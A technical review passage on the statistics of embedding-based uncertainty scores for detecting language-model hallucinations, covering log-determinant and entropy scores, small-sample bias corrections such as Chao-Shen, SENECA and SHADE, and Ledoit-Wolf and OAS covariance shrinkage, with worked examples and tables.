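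The remedy is to fix k and let K vary. Averaging the squared volume over all sets of k + 1 answers gives an unbiased estimate of its expected value for any K above k. Pronzato and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance, and they show how to compute it directly from the sample covariance, without enumerating the sets. With k = 2 and ten answers, it is the average squared area of 120 triangles. In the example of three equally likely strings, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the triangle they form has a squared area of 3/4. The expected value is therefore 1/6, whether there are 10 answers or 40. The k = 2 score depends only on the total variance and the participation ratio, so it ignores finer features of the spectrum. No one appears to have tested it as a detector of hallucinations.

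### The proof for Semantic Volume

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues offer a proof. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the embeddings x₁, …, x_K of one prompt's samples are Gaussian with mean x̄ and covariance Σ. They conclude that, in high dimensions, the log-determinant of the Gram matrix of the unit-length embeddings equals the differential entropy of the x's plus a constant. They omit a factor of ½, which doesn't affect any decisions, but other steps in the proof have more serious problems.

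The proof begins by replacing each vector's length with √(tr Σ), where tr Σ is the total variance. This omits the mean x̄, whose squared length must be added to tr Σ to give the expected squared length. In the replies to a single chat message discussed earlier, the mean appeared to account for about three quarters of the squared length. The proof also assumes that the lengths are nearly equal, which requires a large effective dimension. At a participation ratio of 10, the squared distance of a Gaussian vector from its mean has a standard deviation of about 45 per cent of its average value.

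Dividing by the length then introduces the term K log(K/tr Σ), which the proof drops as a constant. The term is constant only if all prompts have the same total variance, but one would expect total variance to differ between a certain and an uncertain model. If one prompt has twice the total variance of another and K is 20, the dropped terms differ by 13.9.

The theorem can't be true as stated. If the mean is zero and every vector is doubled, the entropy in 20 dimensions rises by 20 log 2, or 13.9, but Semantic Volume doesn't change because the vectors scaled to unit length are the same as before. When the mean is large, doubling the deviations from it increases the angles between the vectors and raises the score. So Semantic Volume does respond to spread in practice, but to spread relative to the length of the mean, which the proof doesn't cover.

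Next, the proof moves from the K × K Gram matrix to the d × d matrix M = XXᵀ/K, where the columns of X are the x's. The Gram matrix has a nonzero determinant only if K ≤ d, and M only if K ≥ d, so both determinants can be nonzero only when K = d. The experiment on trivia answers meets this requirement, with 20 answers and 20 components, but the main experiment doesn't, with 20 rewordings and 10 components. The proof then uses the fact that M converges to Σ + x̄x̄ᵀ as K goes to infinity. This requires far more samples than dimensions, the opposite of the high-dimensional setting in which the theorem is supposed to hold.

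The last step removes the mean's contribution. The correct relation is

log det(Σ + x̄x̄ᵀ) = log det Σ + log(1 + x̄ᵀΣ⁻¹x̄).

The proof has a sign error here, and it again treats the final term as constant because x̄ is fixed. The mean x̄ is fixed for one prompt's samples, but both x̄ and Σ differ between prompts.

According to Theorem 2, Semantic Volume and differential entropy give the same decision on every unlabelled example when each uses its best threshold. This would follow if the two differed by the same constant for every prompt. But the difference varies between prompts and Theorem 1 is only approximate, so prompts near the threshold can receive different decisions.

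Li and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings are Gaussian. They computed each vector's squared Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units of the sample covariance, and compared the quantiles with those of a chi-squared distribution. By their criterion, an R² above 0.8, the fit was good for 90.5 per cent of the questions and 71.4 per cent of the answer sets. This test is weak when samples are scarce, because the covariance is estimated from the same few vectors being tested. With 20 distinct answers in 19 or more dimensions, using the generalised inverse of the covariance makes every squared distance exactly 18.05, whatever the distribution. To get a good fit, Li and colleagues must therefore have used fewer dimensions or some regularization. Even with 10 dimensions, the squared distances of 20 Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of only 2.8, compared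 with 4.5 for the chi-squared distribution.

These faults are in the interpretation and don't change the measured performance. On trivia questions, Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797, against 0.739 for semantic entropy, but the proof doesn't explain this advantage.

### Coding length and groups of meanings

A log-determinant with a ridge does have an exact information-theoretic reading, though for the sample instead of the population. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate*, faced the same difficulty, that entropy is undefined for data confined to a subspace. They turned to lossy compression and asked how many bits per vector one needs to record K vectors with an error of at most ε. Their formula is

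R = ½ log det(I + (d/(Kε²)) ZZᵀ).

This matches a ridged log-determinant, up to a constant and a factor of ½, if the ridge is α = Kε²/d. The ridge can then be read as the permitted error. If the squared error ε² is spread evenly over d coordinates, α is the share in K directions.

The permitted error within the answers' span is therefore √α, which is 0.03 for EigenScore and 0.00001 for Semantic Volume. Semantic Volume's vectors have length one, so two paraphrases with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. Its ridge requires the code to record details tens of thousands of times finer than this change of wording. A permitted error of 0.32 would correspond to α = 0.1. The formula doesn't need a population covariance, so having few samples doesn't invalidate it, but the result describes only the sampled answers.

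Hoche and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues differently, starting from an ideal encoder that gives two answers a cosine of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are then the sizes of the groups of equivalent answers. For a real encoder whose cosines are off by at most ε (now an error in cosine), they prove that no eigenvalue moves by more than √(K(K − 1)) × ε, or 9.5ε for ten answers. If different ideas have a cosine of 0.7, as Schaeffer and colleagues typically found, the bound is 6.6, which guarantees very little because the eigenvalues sum to 10. Hoche and colleagues feed the eigenvalues to a classifier trained on labelled examples rather than relying on a fixed formula.

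Even with an ideal encoder, semantic entropy and the log-determinant can rank sets of answers in opposite orders, although Li and colleagues state that semantic entropy is a special case of Semantic Volume. Suppose ten answers form groups of 8, 1 and 1, and another ten form two groups of 5. Semantic entropy is 0.64 for the first set and 0.69 for the second, so it ranks the second as more uncertain. The log-determinant, computed with Semantic Volume's ridge but without its projection, is −159 for the first set and −181 for the second, so it ranks the first as more uncertain. With ideal embeddings, the log-determinant depends mainly on the number of distinct meanings, and group sizes affect the ranking only among sets with the same number of meanings.

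## Entropy and effective-rank scores from few samples

Unlike a log-determinant, the von Neumann entropy and the effective-number scores have a population value that doesn't depend on the number of answers sampled. Scores computed from ten answers tend to fall below that value, and can fall far below it if the model can give many different answers.

### The ceiling and the downward bias

The similarity matrix of ten sampled answers has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, so its entropy can't exceed log 10, or about 2.30, and its Vendi score, effective rank and participation ratio can't exceed 10. With ten samples, a model that has 50 unrelated answers to a question and one that has 5,000 will both score close to 10 on the last three measures. For K samples the limits are log K and K, and subtracting the average embedding first lowers them to log(K − 1) and K − 1.

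Even well below the ceiling, the scores underestimate the population value on average. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. Suppose we leave out each of ten answers in turn and compute the scaled matrix of the other nine. The average of the resulting ten matrices is the matrix of all ten answers. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so ten answers have at least as much entropy as nine do on average. The same reasoning applies at every sample size, so the expected entropy approaches the population entropy from below. The argument assumes that every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself and that the matrix is computed without subtracting the average answer.

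This bias can create a spurious result when a method subtracts entropies computed from different numbers of answers. Walha and colleagues do this to measure a question's ambiguity, using up to 100 pooled answers and 10 per clarification. Suppose the model ignores the clarifications and always draws from the same 50 equally likely, orthogonal answers. The ambiguity estimate should then be zero, but the expected entropy is 3.63 for 100 draws and 2.18 for 10, so the estimate would be 1.45. Comparing each clarification's entropy with that of ten answers drawn at random from the pool would largely remove this error.

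### The participation ratio

For unit vectors, the inverse of the order-2 score is the average squared cosine over all ordered pairs of the K sampled answers, including K pairs that match an answer with itself and have a cosine of 1. If S is the population score, the squared cosine of two independent answers averages 1/S, as Farnia and colleagues note. The expected inverse of the sample score is therefore exactly 1/K + (1 − 1/K)/S, and the self-pairs are its only source of bias.

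Chanwoo Chun and colleagues derive a similar law for the participation ratio of centred data in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. They consider a table of neurons' responses to stimuli, in which both the stimuli and the neurons are samples from larger populations. With answers in place of stimuli and coordinates in place of neurons, the law is

average of 1/(naive ratio) ≈ 1/K + 1/d + 1/(true ratio).

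The formula works like the rule for resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance largely determines the total. With ten answers (K = 10) and 4,096 coordinates (d = 4,096), the 1/d term is negligible and the 1/K term is 0.1, so a true ratio of 20 produces an estimate of about 6.7 and a true ratio of 200 produces one of about 9.5.

The second figure can't be right for centred data, for which the score can't exceed 9. The law assumes that K, d and the true ratio are all large, and K = 10 is not large enough. The table compares the law with exact results for two simple populations. The first is Gaussian answers that vary equally in the given number of directions, with the average subtracted. The second is unit vectors without centring. Each entry is the harmonic mean of the score.

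| True value | Chun and colleagues' law | Gaussian answers, centred | Unit vectors, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

The law approximates the size of the problem well. A tenfold difference, from 20 to 200, shrinks to about 1.4-fold in every column.

The participation ratio is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both averages of products of table entries. When the same answer appears twice in a product, the factors are not independent, which biases the average. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over combinations in which no answer or coordinate repeats. This makes the numerator and the denominator unbiased separately. Centring introduces products involving four answers, so the method needs at least four answers.

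A ratio of two unbiased estimates is still biased, because noise in the denominator does not average out. Chun and colleagues call this remaining bias inevitable but generally negligible compared with the bias they remove. In a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a very small bias when there were very few stimuli or neurons.

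They also tested it on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096 coordinates, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. As they varied the number of sentences, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant while the naive estimate changed. Correcting for coordinates alone performed as poorly as no correction, as expected when all the coordinates are available. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and falling again. The correction revealed finer differences between layers. The 48 sentences covered many subjects, and there were nearly five times as many of them as the usual ten answers.

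For uncentred unit vectors, the correction leaves out the self-pairs, so the estimate for ten answers is one divided by the average squared cosine over their 45 pairs. When every prompt has the same number of answers, this estimate increases with the naive score, so both rank prompts identically and have the same AUROC. The correction is still useful for reporting a dimensionality or comparing prompts with different numbers of answers.

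The accuracy of the corrected value depends on how the answers are distributed. If they are scattered evenly over 200 directions, all 45 squared cosines carry information, and their average has a standard deviation of only 21 per cent of its mean. Ten answers can then be enough to estimate a dimensionality of 200. If the model instead draws from 50 equally likely orthogonal answers, a squared cosine is 1 for a repeated answer and 0 otherwise, and the standard deviation of the average is 104 per cent of its mean. With probability 0.38, no answer repeats and the estimated dimensionality is infinite. It is safer to average the squared cosines across prompts or batches, since that average is unbiased, and take the inverse only at the end.

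### How many samples the Vendi score needs

Ospanov and Farnia measured how the Vendi score changes with sample size for images, video and text. With a cosine kernel on 768-coordinate image embeddings, the score had almost converged at 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel (also called a radial basis function kernel), it was still rising considerably at 20,000, roughly the practical limit for the computation. The text data, paragraphs GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries, showed the same pattern. The kernels differ because a cosine kernel has no more directions than the embedding has coordinates, while a Gaussian kernel corresponds to vectors in infinitely many dimensions, so new samples keep adding small eigenvalues.

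One remedy is a truncated Vendi score, which keeps the t largest eigenvalue shares, discards the rest, and adds the same amount to each remaining share so that they sum to one again. For any kernel, a number of samples proportional to t is enough for the estimate to converge to the population value of the truncated score. With t = 10,000, the estimate levelled off shortly after 10,000 samples.

Truncation helps little with ten answers. If t is 10 or more, it changes nothing. If t is 5 and the ten answers are orthogonal, truncation keeps five shares and increases each from 0.1 to 0.2, so the score is 5. The truncated score converges sooner because it has a lower maximum and estimates a different quantity, and it does not recover the diversity that the sample missed.

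The order-2 score needs no truncation. Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for every kernel with an error that shrinks like 1/√K, a result that follows from a bound on the eigenvalues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the sorted sample shares and the sorted population shares is at most

√(32 log(2/δ) / K), provided that K ≥ 2 + 8 log(1/δ).

For 95 per cent confidence, the condition requires at least 26 answers. With 26 answers the bound is 2.13, but two lists of shares that each sum to one can be at most √2, or 1.41, apart, so the bound is uninformative until there are 60 answers. With ten answers, the condition allows at most 63 per cent confidence, and the bound is 2.33.

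A bound that holds with high probability for every distribution has to be loose, so its failure at K = 10 doesn't show that the eigenvalues are useless. The average error is easier to bound. For unit vectors, the expected squared distance between the sample and population matrices is (1 − 1/S)/K, and the sorted eigenvalues can't be further apart than the matrices are. With ten answers, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.32. If the model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and an orthogonal one 10 per cent of the time, the error is at most 0.13, which is accurate enough to recognise a confident model. For a population of 200 equal shares of 0.005, the error is close to 0.32, much larger than any of the shares.

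### Grouping the answers by meaning

Discrete semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, so computing it requires no eigenvalues. A classifier puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. With the ideal encoder that Hoche and colleagues assume, this entropy equals the von Neumann entropy. Discrete semantic entropy has the same ceiling and bias, but statisticians and ecologists have studied this version of the problem for decades.

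When the number of possible meanings r is fixed and the number of sampled answers K is large, the sample entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/(2K) on average, whether or not the meanings are equally likely. With three equally likely meanings and ten answers, this formula gives 0.10, and the exact figure is 0.11. One correction is to add this term to the sample entropy, using the number of meanings observed in place of the unknown r. For the model with 50 answers, the average entropy of ten draws is 2.18, and the correction raises it by 0.41 to 2.59, still well below the true entropy of 3.91.

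In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the bias on real answers. They sampled answers from five models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They built one of the sets themselves, and its questions have up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. The true entropy is unknown, so they used a reference value computed from 100 answers and the probabilities the model assigned to them. At the usual sample sizes, the discrete entropy was lower than this reference. Even 100 answers can miss rare meanings, so the true gap may be larger.

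The older of the two corrections compared, by Chao and Shen, estimates the missing mass, the total probability of meanings that did not appear in the sample. The estimate is the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once. The method scales down all the observed shares by this proportion, then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a sample of the same size would include that meaning. Suppose ten answers form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two of the ten answers have a meaning that appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.2 and the shares become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. The entropy estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.42.

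This method fails when all ten answers have different meanings, because the estimated missing mass is then 1, which leaves no observed mass to scale. McCabe and colleagues also count meanings from the eigenvalues of a graph of entailment probabilities. They use the larger of the two counts, or the eigenvalue count alone when every answer has a different meaning. With ten answers, this hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 without correction and 0.69 to 0.83 with it. On multi-step trivia questions with Gemma-3, where there was little to correct, the error fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

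*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) improves the estimate of the missing mass. Its method starts with a guess at that mass, scales the observed shares down to match, and divides the missing part evenly among an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then uses these probabilities to compute how much mass ten fresh draws would miss on average, and adjusts the guess until the two agree.

The tests of SENECA used 72 artificial distributions, from eight families with nine different numbers of categories between 2 and 50, and 1,000 samples of ten items from each distribution. When there were more categories than draws, SENECA had the lowest average error in all eight families. For equally likely categories, its root-mean-square error was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao and Shen's method and 1.39 without correction. With at most ten categories, the gain was much smaller, from 0.33 to 0.25 for equally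 likely ones, and another correction did better in six of the eight families.

SENECA's advantage almost disappeared when McCabe and Huang used the entropies to detect wrong answers from five language models on six datasets. The combined AUROCs of SENECA and four older corrections differed by at most about 0.00055. All five did better than the uncorrected entropy, but a simple count of meanings computed from the graph's eigenvalues ranked highest.

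*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHADE, which estimates the number of meanings. It blends a missing-mass estimate with the trace of a heat kernel on the entailment graph, and gives the graph term more weight when the sample seems to have missed a lot. Pan and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from four models, treated the number of meanings among them as the true number, and tried to recover it from smaller subsamples.

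| Answers used | Average error of the raw count | Average error of SHADE | AUROC, uncorrected entropy | AUROC, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

With ten answers, SHADE was the better estimate but the worse detector. This can happen because a correction that depends on the number of singletons can change the order of the prompts and also adds noise. The method's small-sample correction is also questionable. Pan and colleagues describe subtracting a bias from the count, but their formula adds (k − 1)/(2K), where k is the number of observed meanings. This is the classical correction for an entropy, not for a count. With ten answers, it adds at most 0.45 to the count.

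### Applying the corrections to eigenvalues

The missing-mass methods all rely on repeated meanings. If singletons are rare, the sample probably covers nearly all of the meanings. Embeddings don't provide this evidence, because even paraphrases have slightly different vectors, so every answer counts as a singleton. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same limit for counting the regions into which a neural network divides its inputs. It omits a well-known entropy estimator that depends on samples sharing a region, because nearly every sample falls in a region of its own.

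The classical term (r − 1)/(2K) doesn't apply to the entropy-based effective rank of a covariance matrix either. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) derives the corresponding bias, which is usually negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Its size depends on the whole population spectrum, not just the number of directions, so correcting for it requires knowing the spectrum well enough to make the score unnecessary. The derivation also assumes distinct eigenvalues and a large sample.

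The jackknife requires no formula for the bias. It computes the score with each answer left out in turn and extrapolates from the difference. For ten answers, the corrected entropy is ten times the full entropy minus nine times the average entropy of the nine-answer subsets. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which uses the method for the entropy of averaged predictions, describes it as approximate and not guaranteed to remove the bias when samples are few. It can fail badly when all ten answers are orthogonal. The full entropy is then log 10 and the entropy of each subset is log 9, so the corrected entropy is 3.25, an effective number of about 26, whether the model has 50 possible answers or 5,000.

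Sums of powers of the eigenvalues are easier to estimate. The sum of their squares is the average squared similarity of two different answers. The sum of their cubes is the average product of the three similarities around a triangle of different answers, and higher powers use longer cycles in the same way. Ten answers therefore allow unbiased estimates up to the tenth power, although the higher ones will be noisy. In quantum physics, where the eigenvalues describe a state, *The Keyl-Werner algorithm is not optimal for spectrum estimation* (2026) likewise gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of k-th powers from k or more copies of the state.

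Entropy contains a logarithm, so it is not a finite combination of such sums. McCabe and Huang note that no unbiased entropy estimator exists in general, even for simple categories. However, the corrected order-2 score estimates a lower bound on the population Vendi score, because the order-2 score of any spectrum is at most its Vendi score.

### Order 1, order 2 and the width of the kernel

The von Neumann entropy and the Vendi score have order 1, while the participation ratio has order 2. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the two orders usually agree qualitatively but can differ in size when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to small eigenvalues. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) used 20,000 pairs of a short prefix and its continuation to measure how much the continuations vary beyond what the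 prefixes explain. The effective number for OLMo's training data was 339 at order 1 and 67 at order 2, compared with 297 and 57 for text that OLMo generated by ordinary sampling. The order-1 values are about five times the order-2 values, but both are lower for OLMo's text, which indicates less variety. The two orders also agreed for all three model families and all three ways of generating text.

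The order-1 score, known as the Vendi score, depends more than the order-2 score on small eigenvalues, which ten answers measure worst. Suppose uncentred unit vectors have a typical cosine of 0.7, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas in response to one prompt, and the remaining variation is spread evenly over 100 directions. The order-2 score is then about 1.85 with ten answers and 2.04 in the population, while the Vendi score is about 3.2 with ten answers and 7.3 in the population. Spreading the same variation over 1,000 directions would double the population Vendi score to 14.6 but barely change the ten-answer score.

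The kernel's width determines how close the scores are to the ceiling. A narrow Gaussian kernel assigns almost no similarity to two answers unless they are nearly identical, while a wide one assigns high similarity to every pair. The table gives both scores for two sets of ten answers. Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95 in the first set, which could be paraphrases, and 0.7 in the second. γ again sets the kernel's width, with larger values making it narrower.

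| γ | Cosine 0.95, order 1 | Cosine 0.95, order 2 | Cosine 0.7, order 1 | Cosine 0.7, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.19 | 4.80 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 6.91 | 4.51 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With γ = 100, which one of the published experiments used, paraphrases and different ideas both reach the maximum, so either score only counts distinct strings. With γ = 0.1, both scores are close to 1 for paraphrases and different ideas alike. In this example γ = 1 separates the two best, but the right value depends on the encoder. Ospanov and Farnia's setting for text corresponds to γ = 1.4, so a Vendi score can be far from convergence even with a moderate width.

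A practical rule is to choose the kernel width on separate prompts so that few of the order-2 scores exceed K/2. At high scores, small errors in the score become large errors in the corrected value. With ten answers, a score of 5 gives a corrected value of 9, while a score of 9 gives 81. The width should be the same for every prompt, because setting it from the distances between each prompt's answers, a common default for kernels, would cancel much of the difference in spread that the score is supposed to measure.

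For ten answers, order 2 is usually the better choice because its bias is known exactly for unit vectors and it converges for every kernel. But it nearly ignores rare answers. Suppose one model gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly among 20 rare, unrelated answers, while a second model gives a single alternative the other 20 per cent of the time. The population order-2 scores, 1.56 and 1.47, hardly distinguish the models, whereas the Vendi scores are 3.00 and 1.65. But ten answers typically include only two of the rare ones, which lowers the first model's Vendi score to 1.89 while the second's is still 1.65. Most of the advantage of order 1 is therefore lost at this sample size.

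## Shrinkage estimators and what they do to a score

The bias corrections described so far adjust a score, but statisticians more often adjust the covariance matrix first, by mixing it with a simpler matrix. This is called shrinkage, and it usually gives a more accurate matrix when samples are scarce. If shrinkage replaces the fixed ridge in a log-determinant score for ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, however, the score depends almost entirely on the total variance and the mixing weight.

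### Ledoit–Wolf linear shrinkage

The standard method comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. It estimates the population covariance Σ by

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρμI,

where S is the sample covariance, μ is the average of its d eigenvalues, and the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. The estimate keeps the eigenvectors of S and the total variance, and moves every eigenvalue the same fraction ρ of the way towards μ. This counteracts the tendency of sample eigenvalues to spread out too far.

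The method chooses ρ to minimise the expected squared error, summed over all entries of the matrix. Suppose first that μ is the true average eigenvalue. S is correct on average, so the cross terms cancel and the expected loss has two parts:

E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² = ρ²a² + (1 − ρ)²b², where a² = ‖Σ − μI‖² and b² = E‖S − Σ‖².

Here a² is the error of the simple target μI, and b² is the sampling error of S. The loss is smallest at ρ = b²/(a² + b²), so the target gets more weight when S is noisier. With this ρ, shrinkage removes a fraction ρ of the expected squared error of S.

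Both a² and b² depend on the unknown Σ, so ρ has to be estimated from the data. The sum a² + b² is the expected squared distance between S and μI, so the observed squared distance estimates it. To estimate b², Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that S is the average of K matrices xₖxₖᵀ, one for each sampled vector. The more these matrices scatter around S, the more uncertain their average is, and the estimate of b² is (1/K²) Σ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖². The estimate of b² divided by the estimate of a² + b², capped at 1, is ρ.

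For the four vectors (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), S has eigenvalues 2, 0.5 and 0, and μ is 0.833. The squared distance between S and μI is 2.167. Each of the four matrices xₖxₖᵀ has a squared distance of 4.25 from S, so the estimate of b² is 4 × 4.25/16 = 1.0625, and ρ is 1.0625/2.167 = 0.49. The shrunken eigenvalues are 1.43, 0.66 and 0.41. They still add up to 2.5, but the log-determinant is now −0.95 instead of minus infinity.

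This derivation assumes that the mean is known to be zero. The theory behind the estimate of ρ also assumes that the numbers of samples and dimensions grow together while their ratio stays bounded. In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, the theory was a good approximation with at least 20 observations and 20 variables. Ten answers are fewer than that, and their mean is unknown.

Lancewicki (2017), in *Regularization of the Kernel Matrix via Covariance Matrix Shrinkage Estimation*, allows for the unknown mean and computes ρ from the centred K × K Gram matrix alone. The formula simplifies if all the answers are equally far from their average. Let r be the participation ratio of the sample eigenvalues after centring, which cannot exceed 9 for ten answers. Then

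ρ = (r − 1) / ((K − 2)(1 − r/d)),

which is very nearly (r − 1)/8 for K = 10. In this case, the estimated weight is simply a rescaled participation ratio. Applying Ledoit and Wolf's original formula after centring would give about (r − 1)/10.

### How an estimated ρ differs from a fixed ridge

Shrinkage adds a constant to every eigenvalue, as a ridge does, and then rescales the result:

(1 − ρ)S + ρμI = (1 − ρ)(S + [ρμ/(1 − ρ)]I).

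The constant in square brackets is proportional to the prompt's total variance, so doubling all the embeddings multiplies every shrunken eigenvalue by four and leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. With a fixed ridge, the same doubling can change the ranking.

The disadvantage is that the constant is zero when the variance is zero. The shrunken matrix for ten identical answers is therefore zero, so shrinkage on short factual answers still needs a ridge or a separate rule for this case.

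Shrinkage can also be applied to the Gram matrix instead of the covariance. Lancewicki's regularised Gram matrix is (1 − ρ)G + ρ(tr G/d)I, where G is the centred Gram matrix and tr G is the sum of its eigenvalues. Its log-determinant has ten terms, compared with 4,096 for the covariance, and the two log-determinants can rank prompts differently, as the example below shows.

Lancewicki tested the method on a simulated classification problem with 3 to 30 training points per cluster. An estimated ρ gave fewer errors than a fixed weight of 0.001 at every sample size. This is weak evidence against fixed weights in general, because the comparison included only one, and it was not tuned to the task.

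### A variant for very small samples

Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009) point out in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* that the Ledoit–Wolf estimate of ρ is not guaranteed to be close to optimal when there are very few samples. With a single sample, S equals x₁x₁ᵀ, so the estimated sampling error is zero and the method doesn't shrink S, even though one sample is too few to trust it.

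Something similar can happen with ten answers if a model gives one string five times and another five times. After centring, the ten vectors are x five times and −x five times, so all ten matrices xₖxₖᵀ are identical. The estimated sampling error is again zero, and so is ρ. The log-determinant is minus infinity, the score for complete certainty, although the model is evenly divided. If the split is nine to one, Lancewicki's formula gives ρ = 0.89. Repeated strings are an exception to Ledoit and Wolf's description of their estimator as always invertible.

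Chen, Wiesel and colleagues propose an alternative called oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS). For Gaussian data with mean zero, they derive the best ρ as a function of the unknown Σ. They then insert a guess for Σ, compute ρ, use it to form a better guess, and repeat. The iterations converge to a value of ρ given by a closed formula. For centred answers, with K − 1 in place of the number of samples, this formula gives ρ ≈ (r + 1)/K, capped at 1. Both splits above have r = 1, so OAS gives ρ = 0.2 for each. The evenly divided prompt gets the higher score because its total variance is larger.

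In their simulations, OAS had a smaller matrix error than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage when samples were few. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) also notes that Ledoit–Wolf can fall noticeably short of the optimum with few samples, and that OAS does better in that setting if the data are Gaussian and the target is the identity. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends OAS to data with an unknown mean, such as answers to a prompt.

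### The shrunken log-determinant of ten answers

After centring over the ten answers, at least 4,087 sample eigenvalues are zero, and shrinkage changes each of these to ρμ. Writing s₁, …, s₉ for the remaining eigenvalues, the log-determinant is

log det Σ̂ = 4,096 log μ + 4,087 log ρ + Σᵢ log(ρ + (1 − ρ)sᵢ/μ).

The last sum has only nine terms and can't exceed 55. A 1.4 per cent increase in total variance would add as much to the first term. The score therefore ranks prompts almost exactly by log μ + log ρ, or equivalently by total variance times ρ.

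Suppose prompts A and B each get ten answers, five for each of two rival claims, and the wording varies equally in eight other directions. The difference between the claims accounts for a third of the variance for prompt A and five ninths for prompt B. All the answers to a prompt are equally far from their average, so the simplified Ledoit–Wolf formula applies. The table also includes prompt A with its variance doubled and a prompt with nine equal eigenvalues.

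| Prompt | Total variance | r | ρ | Contribution of nine directions | Contribution of the other 4,087 | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0.626 | −29.8 | −35,909.6 | −35,939.4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.250 | −26.3 | −39,657.5 | −39,683.8 |
| A, variance doubled | 2 | 6 | 0.626 | −23.5 | −33,076.7 | −33,100.3 |
| Nine equal eigenvalues | 1 | 9 | 1 | −74.9 | −33,994.7 | −34,069.6 |

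The nine directions in which the answers differ contribute less than 0.3 per cent of each total. In the last row, ρ reaches 1, so the estimate equals μI and the score depends only on the total variance.

If ρ were the same for every prompt, the shrunken log-determinant would rank prompts in almost the same order as total variance. With ρ fixed at 0.5, the difference in shape between A's and B's spectra would affect the score only as much as a 0.07 per cent change in total variance. The shrunken log-determinant adds little to the trace except the estimated ρ, which here is a rescaled participation ratio. It weights this ratio heavily, so B would need 2.5 times A's total variance to match A's score, compared with 1.35 times for an unshrunken log-determinant of the nine eigenvalues.

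The Gram matrix version reverses the order, with a log-determinant of −16.6 for A and −14.0 for B. A larger ρ raises the eigenvalues that were zero but lowers most of the others by the factor 1 − ρ. The first effect dominates when there are 4,087 zero eigenvalues, and the second when there is one. Two programs could therefore both compute a log-determinant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and still rank different prompts as more uncertain.

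Shrinking the covariance before computing an effective number also gives misleading results. The exponential of the entropy rises from 7.6 to 746 for prompt A and from 5.0 to 47 for prompt B. These figures exceed the usual ceiling of 9 because shrinkage spreads a share ρ of the variance evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, not because it detects unseen meanings. Adding another 4,096 coordinates that never vary would raise prompt A's figure by about half.

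Shrinkage raises the participation ratio from 6 to 42 for A and from 3 to 5.3 for B. Removing the small-sample bias with the exact Gaussian formula would give 19 and 4.7. Shrinkage overshoots because, as Ledoit and Wolf explain, the best shrunken eigenvalues are less spread out than the true ones, to allow for errors in the eigenvectors. This compromise is reasonable for estimating the matrix, but it biases measurements of dimensionality.

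### The noise in an estimated ρ

Estimating ρ separately for each prompt makes the score depend on one more random quantity. Suppose the answers are Gaussian and vary equally in 20 directions. With ten answers, the logarithm of the total variance has a standard deviation of about 0.105. The OAS weight ρ averages about 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The two logarithms are independent in this case, so log μ + log ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is about 14 per cent higher than if ρ were fixed.

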